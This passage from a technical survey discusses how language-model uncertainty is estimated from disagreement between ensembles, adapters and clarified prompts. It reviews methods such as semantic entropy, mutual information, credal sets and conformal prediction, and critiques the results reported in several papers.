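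A second model matters most when the first gives the same wrong answer every time, so that its semantic entropy is zero. Researchers have looked for disagreement among adapters trained on one base model, copies of a model with noise added to their parameters, and models from different developers.

### What the ensemble stands for

None of these three sources provides draws from a true posterior, so the meaning of their disagreement depends on what differs between the models.

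| Source | What differs | What the models share | What disagreement reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters on one base model | Random choices and settings in fine-tuning | Everything the base model learned | What the fine-tuning data leave open |
| Noise-perturbed copies | Small random changes to the parameters | All of their training | How sensitive an answer is to those changes |
| Models from different developers | Training data and methods | Much of the public web | Gaps in knowledge, but also differences in skill and style |

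Adapters can differ in more than their random starting points. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) vary which matrices they adapt, the size of the adapters, the learning rate and the sample of training data. They describe the result as a sensitivity analysis of fine-tuning choices that the data don't determine.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared noisy copies of a model with models from different developers as sources of disagreement. To make the copies, they kept the strongest directions of each weight matrix and added random noise to the rest. The copies sometimes improved error detection, but less than models from different developers did.

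Hamidieh and colleagues weight the models from different developers equally because they consider them similarly accurate, but on NQ-open the models' accuracy ranged from 37% to 60%.

Ensembles also have a frequentist interpretation, which does not require a posterior. Training involves random choices, and a deep ensemble of separately trained networks estimates how much the result would vary if training were repeated. This variation does not reveal errors that all the networks share. Similarly, repeating a survey with new respondents shows how much the result depends on who took part, but not whether a misleading questionnaire biases every result in the same direction.

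This account fits networks that differ only in their random choices. For adapters, only the fine-tuning is repeated. Models from different developers don't come from a single procedure, and are more like a panel of experts chosen because they were available.

### The part of the error that disagreement can reveal

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measure how much of a model's avoidable error an ensemble can detect. A model's loss is its average surprise at the true next token. Part of this is irreducible, because even a perfect model couldn't predict every token. If $\bar L$ is the average loss of the models, $L_{\text{pool}}$ the loss of their combined prediction and $E$ the irreducible loss, then

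$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{pool}} - E)}_{\text{invisible}}$$

Disagreement between the models measures how much combining them reduces the error, but not the error that remains afterwards, which includes every mistake the models share.

They mainly combine models with a geometric average, which averages the log-probabilities and rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to one. The visible part is then the average KL divergence from the combined prediction to each model, which doesn't depend on which token is correct. This is reverse mutual information with a geometric average instead of an arithmetic one.

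Suppose the correct answer is certainly Paris, so the irreducible loss is zero. Two models each give Paris a probability of 0.1, and they may or may not prefer the same wrong city.

| Probabilities of Paris, Rome and London | Average loss | Visible part | Invisible part | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 2.303 | 0.407 | 1.896 | 0.310 |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) for both | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 | 0 |

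The models are equally wrong in both rows, but their disagreement reveals a small part of the error in the first row and none of it in the second. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also point out that the models' average entropy, the aleatoric term in the standard decomposition, includes any ignorance the models share, as in the birthday example.

They compared public language models of many sizes on text from August 2026. Within each family, both parts of the loss fell as a power of the number of parameters, and the invisible part fell faster. For the Qwen models, the exponents were 0.118 for the visible part and 0.276 for the invisible part. A tenfold increase in parameters would therefore reduce the visible part by about 24% and the invisible part by 47%, so disagreement would account for a growing share of the remaining error.

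This is encouraging for ensembles of large models, but the share depends on an estimate of the irreducible loss, which nobody knows for real text. The study also measures disagreement over tokens, so some of the disagreement is about wording. Disagreement over meanings may not follow the same trend.

The more training the models shared before being trained separately, the less they disagreed, again following a power law. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that LoRA ensembles miss some of the uncertainty that even separately trained models of the same kind would show.

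### Does disagreement collapse in larger models?

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), Andreas Kirsch argues that disagreement between models can collapse as the models grow. He found this in image classifiers, and suggests that a large network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones, so averaging reduces the differences between large networks. If each network effectively averaged 100 independent predictions, the variance between networks would be a hundredth of the variance between the individual predictions.

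If this explanation is right, some of the disagreement moves inside each network, where comparing whole networks can't detect it. Low disagreement would then be weak evidence that the models have learned the answer. Kirsch also found that splitting a large network into different sub-models could recover some of the lost disagreement.

In the language-model results, disagreement declines gradually as models grow. The exponents for the public families ranged from 0.118 to 0.200. If these trends continued, a thousandfold increase in size would leave 25% to 44% of the original disagreement. That decline would be enough to make a fixed threshold unreliable, because a score that was ordinary for small models could be unusually high for large ones.

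### Programs written by two models

Wei and colleagues tested their Ensemble Semantic Entropy on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. For each problem, they used 12 programs, either all from one model or six from each of two. They clustered the programs by their outputs on test inputs that another model had written in advance.

A second model can help when the first keeps making the same mistake. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote three versions of a program that looked different but made the same mistake, so their semantic entropy was zero. GLM4-9B made a different mistake, so the combined programs formed two clusters and the entropy rose.

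To find out how common such errors were, Wei and colleagues took easy problems with six programs each and kept those where at least three programs were wrong. When all six programs came from the same model, at least five behaved identically on 49% of these problems for Qwen3-8B and 31% for GLM4-9B. With three programs from each model, the figure was 6%. Part of this drop is automatic, because any five programs must now include some from both models. But the drop would have been much smaller if the two models usually made the same mistakes.

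The main experiment measured the correlation between entropy and correctness, where correctness is the average share of hidden tests that the 12 programs passed. A more negative correlation is better. The table also shows how each partner did alone, using the version of the score that counts programs.

| Model | Alone | Partner | Partner alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.674 | GLM4-9B | −0.737 | −0.740 |
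| gpt-oss-20B | −0.596 | Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.668 | −0.712 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.686 | Qwen3-8B | −0.674 | −0.704 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.668 | Qwen3-8B | −0.674 | −0.699 |
| Qwen3-Coder-485B | −0.630 | gpt-oss-120B | −0.669 | −0.664 |
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.669 | gpt-oss-20B | −0.596 | −0.675 |

Qwen3-8B improved a lot when paired, but GLM4-9B did almost as well alone. Pairing Qwen3-Coder-485B with gpt-oss-120B gave a slightly weaker correlation than gpt-oss-120B alone. The small gain for gpt-oss-120B in the last row disappears if one uses string probabilities instead of counts. The correlation was then −0.675 alone and −0.674 with its partner. The strongest evidence for combining models is the gpt-oss-20B pair, which clearly did better than either member alone.

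These correlations are also not fully comparable, because each uses the correctness of its own 12 programs. Adding a partner therefore changes both the uncertainty score and the correctness values it is used to predict.

In a more practical test, the system chose a program from the largest cluster and returned it if entropy was low enough, and otherwise abstained. Wei and colleagues set the threshold so that the system returned only 5% of the chosen programs that failed. With gpt-oss-20B alone, it then returned 41% of those that passed, compared with 60% when Qwen3-Coder-30B was added. Adding GLM4-9B to Qwen3-8B raised the figure from 40% to 72%, but the table has no result for GLM4-9B alone.

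Some of the improvement at this strict threshold may come from ties. The single-model figure for gpt-oss-20B almost exactly doubled, to 81%, when the threshold allowed 10% of failures. This would happen if many problems had zero entropy and the calculation interpolated between accepting none and all of them. The pair reached 87% at that threshold, so its advantage was much smaller. Breaking such ties is still useful, because a single model's entropy can't rank problems where all its programs behave identically.

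Wei and colleagues also used the score to save computation. Two small models tried each problem first, and the system used a much larger model only if they disagreed too much or too few of their programs passed the public tests. With Qwen3-Coder-485B as the larger model, the system solved 86.1% of problems. A method that used only the large model solved 87.7% but needed about three times as much computation. Replacing the pair with one small model lowered the success rate to 81.8%. The system accepted the single model's answers more often without using the large model, but more of those accepted answers were wrong.

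All of these experiments use total entropy, so they show that combining answers from two models can help, but not how well mutual information would work alone.

### Comparing answers from five developers

Hamidieh and colleagues report the disagreement term separately. They used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, and compared answers with sentence embeddings instead of sorting them into clusters. One model at a time is the reference, whose answers the score has to judge. If $s$ is the similarity of two answers, the terms for reference model $i$ are

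$$A_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}[s(r,r')],\qquad T_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}[s(r,q)],\qquad E_i = T_i - A_i$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are two answers from the reference model, and $q$ is an answer from a randomly chosen model in the ensemble. $A_i$ measures how much the reference model's answers vary, $T_i$ measures how much they differ from the ensemble's answers, and $E_i$ is the disagreement term.

The comparison used ten answers from the reference model and two from each of the five models, so that both sets had ten answers. The table shows the AUROC for seven tasks, averaged over the five reference models.

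| Task | Variation within the model | Disagreement term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| German–English translation | 0.742 | 0.704 | 0.867 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| AmbigQA | 0.716 | 0.520 | 0.753 |
| GSM8K | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

The translation row is an average of the results for individual models. A summary table in the paper gives much lower values for this task, which contradict those results.

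The total did better than self-consistency on all ten tasks, with the largest gain, 0.15, on HotpotQA. It also raised the AUROC on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the disagreement term alone did worse than self-consistency on seven of the ten tasks and was close to chance on AmbigQA.

The experiments used only 100 questions per task. On CoQA and translation, the models were right at least 91% of the time, so each AUROC depends on three to nine wrong answers. The HotpotQA result is more reliable because each model got 29 to 42 questions wrong.

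The disagreement term is probably weak partly because it also rises when only the reference model is right. If that model correctly answers an obscure question and the other four get it wrong, the correct answer gets a high disagreement score. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the term worked better on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right, with a correlation of 0.72 across tasks. It worked badly for summaries, because there are many good ways to summarise an article.

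The term was most useful when the reference model's answers hardly varied. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest variation, wrong answers had clearly higher disagreement than right ones. The difference shrank as variation increased. This is a good reason to consult other models even when one model seems certain. Some earlier systems instead consult another model only when the first one's answers vary enough.

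Sampling more answers from one model didn't make up for leaving out the others. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, 20 answers from one model gave AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.84, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.84 to 0.93. Using five models took longer because the program had to load each one. On one graphics processor, generating two answers from each of the five took about 392 seconds, compared with 244 for ten answers from one model.

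Part of the benefit may be that other models answer correctly when the reference model doesn't. The total is low when the ensemble's answers resemble the reference model's, so it works much like a vote. In tests with a single helper model on TriviaQA, larger and more capable helpers gave larger improvements. That makes the score useful for catching errors, but it doesn't show that the score measures what the reference model could learn.

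### Why the similarity gap is not mutual information

The disagreement term can be zero when the models differ, and it can even be negative. To see this, give answers a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 otherwise. If the reference model gives meaning $c$ a probability $p(c)$ and another model gives it $q(c)$, the term is

$$\sum_c p(c)\,[p(c)-q(c)]$$

Suppose the other model always answers Paris. If the reference model is evenly split between Paris and Rome, the term is zero. If it gives Paris probability 0.6 and Rome 0.4, two of its answers match each other 52% of the time, but one of its answers matches the other model's 60% of the time, so the term is 0.52 − 0.60 = −0.08. Mutual information would be positive in both cases.

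Averaging the results over every choice of reference model cancels out the negative values. With equal weights and this all-or-nothing similarity, the average is the variance of the models' probabilities for each meaning, summed over all meanings. This is the epistemic part of the variance measure that Sale and colleagues proposed, applied to meanings instead of class labels.

There is also a problem with estimating the terms from two answers. The formula for the within-model term averages over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. With $n$ answers, $n$ of the $n^2$ pairs are such self-pairs, and each has a similarity of 1. The estimate is therefore too low by a predictable factor:

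$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A_i] = \frac{n-1}{n}\,A_i$$

With ten answers, the estimate averages 90% of the correct value. With two, it averages half, and with one, it is always zero. Comparisons with other models contain no self-pairs, so the program's subtraction adds most or all of the missing amount to the disagreement term.

For example, suppose several identical models are each evenly split between Paris and Rome. The within-model term should be 0.5 and the disagreement should be zero. But with two answers from each model, the within-model estimate averages 0.25. The total, computed by comparing the reference model with the others, averages 0.5, so the program computes an average disagreement of 0.25 between identical models. An ambiguous question therefore appears to cause disagreement, as it does with the small-sample bias of mutual information.

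This doesn't undermine the main results for the total, because the total doesn't depend on how the program splits it. But it makes the separate disagreement scores hard to interpret if both terms use the same two answers. Leaving out the self-pairs and dividing by $n(n-1)$ solves this.

### Collaborative Entropy on 200 questions

Sun and colleagues tested their Collaborative Entropy, the sum of semantic entropy and a disagreement term, on 200 TriviaQA questions. With equal weights, the sum equals Ensemble Semantic Entropy and the disagreement term equals semantic mutual information. Unlike Wei and colleagues, they also tested the disagreement term alone.

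| Score | AUROC with Llama and Qwen | AUROC with Llama, Qwen and Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Average semantic entropy | 0.670 | 0.687 |
| Disagreement term alone | 0.661 | 0.716 |
| Collaborative Entropy | 0.683 | 0.772 |

Disagreement did slightly better than semantic entropy once there were three models. Sun and colleagues interpret the higher values in the last column as a benefit of larger ensembles. But the system's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 37.5% when they added Mistral, so the scores were tested on a different set of errors.

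The differences with two models are probably too small to matter. According to the paper, average semantic entropy equals the first term of Collaborative Entropy, but the table lists an AUROC of 0.670 for the former and 0.666 for the latter. With three models, the two scores are 0.673 and 0.687. That unexplained difference is about as large as the two-model gain of 0.013. Collaborative Entropy also improved accuracy no more than semantic entropy did when the system abstained from uncertain questions.

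On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the AUROC was 0.878 with three models but 0.811 with two copies of each. Duplicating every model doesn't change the true value of the score, so the drop probably comes from sampling or differences in the evaluation, and it gives a rough idea of the noise in these results.

Sun and colleagues suggest using the two terms to diagnose why a system is uncertain. They interpret high entropy with low disagreement as a sign that several reasonable answers exist. That interpretation would be right for the Harry Potter release dates, but wrong for a person's birthday if all the models made the same range of guesses.

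### Answering only when no adapter's view rules it out

Manchingal and colleagues use disagreement between adapters to decide which answers to return, without turning the disagreement into a score. Their credal language model keeps the adapters' predictions as a credal set. An answer's lower probability is the smallest that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. The system returns a single answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise, it returns all the answers that this test doesn't eliminate.

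For example, if one adapter gives Paris 0.8 and Lyon 0.1, while another gives them 0.4 and 0.5, Lyon's upper probability of 0.5 exceeds Paris's lower probability of 0.4, so the system returns both. If both adapters give Paris 0.6 and Lyon 0.3, the averages are the same, but the system returns only Paris.

For open-ended answers, the program writes several completions and records every adapter's probability for each. It groups completions that all the adapters classify as having the same meaning, and adds up their probabilities. It then adds any probability that an adapter gives to unwritten completions to the upper limits, because those completions could have any meaning. Missing completions can therefore only make the system more cautious.

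Grouping answers by meaning can remove disagreements about how an answer begins. If one adapter is more likely to start with "Paris" and another with "The", they disagree on the first token, even though both may name the same city.

On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time, with an accuracy of 89% to 98%. It committed less often when the context supplied with the questions was corrupted, as it should, but the rate only fell from 87%–92% to 65%–71%. On open-ended questions, when all methods answered the same share of questions, Manchingal and colleagues' method was more accurate than the competing methods, including semantic entropy, by up to 19 percentage points on CoQA and 9.5 on TriviaQA.

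The rule has no threshold to tune, but it ignores uncertainty that the adapters share. If they all give Paris 0.51 and Lyon 0.49, the system commits to Paris. It reports a confidence of 0.51, so a user could require a higher value, but that would bring back a threshold. Adding adapters can only widen the intervals, so commitment rates from ensembles of different sizes are not comparable.

### Errors that all the models share

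None of these methods can use disagreement to detect an error that every model makes. Sun and colleagues prove that Collaborative Entropy is zero exactly when all the models put all their probability on the same meaning. The formula does not include the correct answer, so the score is zero even when that meaning is wrong.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the models rarely make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, and a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of ten. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. But if half of each model's errors are cases where both models give the same wrong answer, the figure falls to 79%, which is not much better than one model alone.

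TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which different models may share. In Hamidieh and colleagues' experiments, adding the other models raised the AUROC on this dataset only from 0.533 to 0.557. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gain to the variety of valid answers, but shared misconceptions could also explain it. Checking whether the models gave the same wrong answers or different correct ones could separate these explanations.

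Choosing models from different developers probably helps, but many of them are trained on the same web pages, and some are trained on other models' output. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when models have similar training data. The pairs of programs from Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B suggest that many errors still differ between models, at least for small models on easy programming problems.

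*Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes a way to detect confident errors with only one model. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits, so logits of 12 and 10 give two tokens the same probabilities (0.88 and 0.12) as logits of 2 and 0. The method groups answers by meaning but measures confidence with logits rather than probabilities, so it can give different scores to two questions that both have a semantic entropy of zero.

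This takes much less computation than running several models, but it needs access to the logits, which many commercial services don't provide. A theoretical objection is that the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the loss unchanged. The overall level of the logits may still be related to a model's knowledge, but the loss doesn't require this, and the relationship could differ between models. A model might also produce a misconception with high logits if the misconception appears often in its training data.

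## Using different readings of the prompt

Mutual information needs something that varies between answers, which can be the question instead of the model. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) varies the question by adding clarifications. For "Who is the president of this country?", a language model writes several clarifications, each naming a different country, such as the United States. The method adds each clarification to the question, samples ten answers to each version, and groups the answers by meaning. It works with any model one can query because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

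If $Z$ is the reading of the question $x$ and $C$ is the meaning of the answer, the decomposition is

$$H(C \mid x) = I(C;Z \mid x) + \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,H(C \mid z, x)$$

The formula is the same as for an ensemble, with readings in place of models, but Hou and colleagues reverse the labels. They treat the mutual information as aleatoric and the average entropy within each reading as epistemic. They reason that a clarification removes ambiguity, so if the answers to a clarified question still vary, the model probably doesn't know the answer.

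### A cup with two winners

Suppose a user asks "Who won the cup?" and is equally likely to mean the 2022 men's football World Cup or the 2023 women's World Cup. The correct answer is Argentina for the men's and Spain for the women's.

| Men's reading | Women's reading | Total entropy | Between readings | Within readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Argentina | Always Spain | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
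| Always Argentina | Spain or England, equally often | 1.040 | 0.693 | 0.347 |

In the first row, the pooled answers are half Argentina and half Spain, so their entropy is log 2, or 0.693. Each reading has only one answer, so the within-reading term is zero and all the uncertainty comes from the ambiguity of the question. In the second row, the pooled probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, with an entropy of 1.040. The entropy is zero for the men's reading and 0.693 for the women's, for an average of 0.347. Subtracting this average from the pooled entropy still gives 0.693, because each answer is possible under only one reading.

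The arithmetic would be the same if $Z$ were a choice between two models answering one clear question. Suppose one model always named Argentina and the other named Spain or England. The 0.693 would then count as epistemic and the 0.347 as aleatoric. The formula only separates differences between groups of answers from variation within them. The labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" depend on what distinguishes the groups, and on whether the user or more knowledge could settle the difference.

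Even when $Z$ is a reading, the labels can be wrong. If the two versions merely reword a clear question about the men's final, and the model answers Argentina to one and France to the other, the between-readings term is still 0.693. If a clarification mentions the women's World Cup but no year, the model might name both Spain and the United States because both have won it. The within-reading term then reflects ambiguity that the clarification failed to remove. Hou and colleagues therefore treat the within-reading term as epistemic only by assuming that ambiguous input is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. They acknowledge that this differs from the traditional definition, and concentrate on the between-readings term.

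The result also depends on how likely each reading is. If 95% of users mean the men's tournament, the mutual information in the first row falls from 0.693 to 0.199. A clarifying model that gives equal weight to a sensible reading and a far-fetched one would greatly overstate the ambiguity. If Germany had won both tournaments, the mutual information would be zero. That is the right result for deciding whether to ask the user, since their reply wouldn't change the answer, but it means the score can't detect every ambiguous question.

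Small samples bias the estimate upward, as they do with ensembles, but here the bias makes missing knowledge look like ambiguity. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday, so its answers are spread evenly over 365 dates. With five rewordings of the question and ten answers to each, the estimated mutual information would be about 1.5 nats, although the true value is zero. A system that relied on this estimate would ask the user to clarify a question that was already clear.

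### How well clarifications reveal ambiguity

Hou and colleagues tested the between-readings term with GPT-3.5 on 200 AmbigQA questions, which are search queries that annotators marked as ambiguous or clear, and on AmbigInst, their own set of artificial instructions. The table shows the AUROC for telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones.

| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
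| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Between readings, clarifications from a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.671 | not tested |
| Between readings, clarifications from a GPT model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Between readings, the dataset's own clarifications | 0.898 | 0.967 |

Semantic entropy did little better than chance on AmbigQA, possibly because a model often answers under one reading without mentioning the others. A model that takes every question about a cup to mean the men's tournament would always answer Argentina, so its semantic entropy would be zero. Clarifications make it answer under the other reading too, so this method's total entropy can be higher than the entropy of the model's answers to the original question.

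The last row shows that the main difficulty is finding the readings. A real system can't use the dataset's clarifications, because they exist only for questions that someone has already examined. AmbigQA notes that many of its ambiguities become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages, so detecting ambiguity also takes knowledge. If a model doesn't know that a film opened on different dates in different countries, it is unlikely to suggest naming the country in a question about the release date.

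Hou and colleagues also tried to approximate an ensemble with a single model, which answered each question with five different sets of worked examples in the prompt. The method's aleatoric term averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions, and its AUROC on AmbigQA was 0.536. Changing the examples apparently didn't produce the kind of variation that separately trained models would show.

They used the total entropy to detect wrong answers. It scored 0.723 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.638 for semantic entropy, and 0.897 on GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 0.882. But the prompts for this test asked for rephrasings rather than clarifications, so these results provide little evidence about whether the two terms measure what their names suggest.

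The clarifications are also useful because the system can offer them to the user as options. Hou and colleagues treated one of the valid answers to an ambiguous question as the one the user wanted, and found that the model's answers were more likely to include it as the number of clarifications grew. A single number from an ensemble of models doesn't give the user such options.

### Replacing the clusters with similarities

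Walha and colleagues' method, Spectral Uncertainty, kept the clarifications but used von Neumann entropy instead of clusters. GPT-4o wrote up to ten clarifications of each question, and the model under test gave ten answers to each clarification. The table shows the AUROC for two tasks. The between-readings term was used to detect ambiguity on AmbigQA and AmbigInst, and the total uncertainty was used to detect wrong answers on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The heat-kernel column shows results for the similarity-based method of Nikitin and colleagues.

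| Dataset | Model | Semantic entropy | Heat kernel | Clarifications with clusters | Spectral Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Phi-4 | 0.533 | 0.499 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| AmbigQA | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.461 | 0.456 | 0.595 | 0.604 |
| AmbigInst | Phi-4 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.717 | 0.864 |
| AmbigInst | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.559 | 0.558 | 0.697 | 0.860 |
| TriviaQA | Phi-4 | 0.847 | 0.862 | 0.895 | 0.919 |
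| TriviaQA | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.716 | 0.720 | 0.828 | 0.848 |
| Natural Questions | Phi-4 | 0.762 | 0.828 | 0.819 | 0.816 |
| Natural Questions | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.749 | 0.750 |

Another baseline, predictive kernel entropy, uses similarities between sentence embeddings without clarifications. It reached 0.759 on AmbigInst with Phi-4, better than using clarifications with clusters, but was close to chance on AmbigQA.

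The comparison between the last two columns is the fairest, because both methods used the same kind of clarifications and the same number of answers to each. The methods without clarifications had only ten answers per question, while the others could have up to a hundred and also used GPT-4o. The extra answers and the use of GPT-4o may account for some of the advantage in detecting wrong answers. The differences between the last two columns are small, except on AmbigInst and for Phi-4 on AmbigQA. With only 200 AmbigQA questions, the gain of 0.009 for Llama 4 Maverick could easily be due to chance.

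The large gains on AmbigInst may not come from graded similarity. Spectral Uncertainty computes the similarity of two answers from their embeddings $\phi(y)$ and $\phi(y')$, which have length one:

$$k(y,y') = e^{-\gamma\,\|\phi(y)-\phi(y')\|^2}$$

According to Azizi, the AmbigInst experiments used $\gamma = 100$. Two answers whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.9 would then have a kernel similarity of about two in a billion, compared with 0.82 for $\gamma = 1$. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.99, the kernel similarity is 0.14. With this setting, almost any two answers that aren't near-copies count as entirely different. This may work well for short outputs, such as numbers or sorted lists, because a small change in the text often makes the answer wrong. But it would mean the method did better here by drawing sharper distinctions than the clusters did.

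Neither Hou and colleagues nor Walha and colleagues tested the within-reading term separately. Their experiments support the between-readings term as a sign of ambiguity and the total as a sign of error, but do not show how well the within-reading term measures missing knowledge.

### Consistent answers and missing answers

Azizi tested both terms using conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers instead of one. The method uses questions with known answers to set a threshold so that the set should contain the correct answer with a chosen probability, here 90%. Azizi's program takes the clusters shared by all the clarifications and adds them to the set, starting with the most common. It allows larger sets when either uncertainty term is high, with an adjustable weight on the within-reading term.

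Azizi warns that in the cluster-based version, the within-reading term is zero whenever each clarification gets a consistent answer, even if the answers differ between clarifications. For a clear question, his program uses rewordings instead of clarifications. If a model always gives the same date of birth for any one rewording, but the date differs between rewordings, the method attributes all the uncertainty to the question, although the model doesn't know the date. It follows that the term is also zero when the consistent answers are wrong. A model that always names France for the men's tournament and England for the women's gets the same two values as one that always answers correctly.

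The experiments covered 2,104 questions from six datasets and three models of about 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each model wrote five clarifications of each question and gave ten answers to each clarification. The between-readings term detected labelled ambiguity with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.63, even though Walha and colleagues had used the same AmbigQA and AmbigInst questions. A likely reason is that the small models wrote their own clarifications instead of relying on GPT-4o, though Azizi also set $\gamma$ to 1 throughout.

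The within-reading term was slightly better than total entropy at identifying questions where no sampled answer was correct. Averaged over four data splits, its AUROC was higher in 15 of 17 usable combinations of model and dataset, but the average gain was only 0.012. Giving this term its own weight barely changed the size of the answer sets, which averaged about 2.21 answers either way. The best weight varied greatly between splits, so Azizi advises against treating it as a measure of how ambiguous a dataset is.

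A more serious limit was that the model often never gave the correct answer. On SimpleQA, the Gemma model's 50 answers included the correct one for only 21% of test questions, so no threshold could reach 90%, because the set can contain only answers the model has given. When the correct answer is missing, a search is likely to help more than a better split of the uncertainty.

### Reading the cause from the answers

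Another approach is to ask a second language model why the sampled answers differ. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden and mentioned that he served until July, while others named Arthur Meighen and mentioned that he took office that month. Counting the names would show only that the answers disagreed, but the added details make clear that the model had the facts and interpreted "in 1920" in different ways.

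The program draws ten answers to each question and keeps the questions with high entropy. The second model, usually o1-mini, then attributes the disagreement to an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. If knowledge is missing, it also names the fact or concept. This could be more useful than a number, because the system could look up that fact or concept.

To test the labels, Nan and colleagues clarified every question and measured how much the entropy of the answers fell. If the labels are right, entropy should fall most for questions labelled ambiguous.

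| Dataset | Model | Ambiguous question | Both | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Llama 3 8B | 37% | 28% | 24% |
| AmbigQA | GPT-3.5 | 42% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | Llama 3 8B | 67% | 54% | 52% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | GPT-3.5 | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The order is as expected, but the differences are modest. Clarification still reduced entropy by 24% to 52% on questions labelled as missing knowledge. Some of this reduction would happen without clarification, because the program selected questions on which the first ten answers disagreed, and a fresh sample would probably disagree less. A clarification can also give the model a hint about the answer. A useful control would be to sample again from the original question and subtract the resulting fall in entropy from the fall after clarification.

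Nan and colleagues acknowledge that this test is indirect and can't measure how often the labels are right. They chose not to rely on AmbigQA's human labels because such labels are subjective and a question that is ambiguous to people may not be ambiguous to the model. The concern is reasonable, but comparing the two sets of labels would still have been informative.

They tested the named gaps by searching the web for each one and adding a short explanation to the question. On uncertain questions from a difficult physics test, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30% to 72%, while Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. In a sample of 40 physics and chemistry questions, the model still got 23 wrong after receiving the explanation, mostly because of faulty logic or calculation. Comparing this with a search for the question itself would show how much of GPT-4o's gain came from identifying the gap and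 how much from having any relevant text.

Iterative prompting, a method by Yadkori and colleagues, feeds a model's earlier answers back into the prompt and measures how much its later answers depend on them. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the score as the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the answers and the product of their separate distributions. They say it relies on the assumption that earlier answers don't affect aleatoric uncertainty. They tested error detection with Qwen3-14B, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. Iterative prompting scored 0.014 on AmbigQA and 0.204 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.421 and 0.641 for semantic entropy.

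### Separate scores for wording, knowledge and sampling

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, score three sources of uncertainty by varying one thing at a time and computing the semantic entropy of five answers. For the input score, the model answers five rewordings of the question. For the knowledge score, five LoRA adapters trained with different random seeds answer the original question. For the decoding score, one model answers the original question five times with random sampling.

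For the input and knowledge scores, the models always output the most likely next token, so each rewording or adapter gives one fixed answer and has zero entropy. The scores are therefore also mutual informations, between the answer and the rewording or the adapter, with weights that depend on the answers' probabilities. The table shows each score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Dataset | Model | Input | Knowledge | Decoding |
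|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

The knowledge score was no better than chance on TriviaQA, although trivia questions mainly test knowledge. This result probably reflects the adapters more than the models' knowledge. The adapters were small, started from the same base model, and were trained for only one pass over the same data. If they nearly always gave the same answer, the score would be zero for almost every question and its AUROC would be close to 0.5.

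The input score worked better, but its name is misleading. The rewordings preserve the question's meaning, so an ambiguous question stays ambiguous in all five versions. If the model answers every version of "Who won the cup?" as a question about the men's tournament, the input score is zero. If the model lacks the information to answer a clear question, rewording it may change the answer and raise the score. The score measures sensitivity to wording, which can be a sign of missing knowledge, so a high value isn't a good reason to ask the user for clarification.

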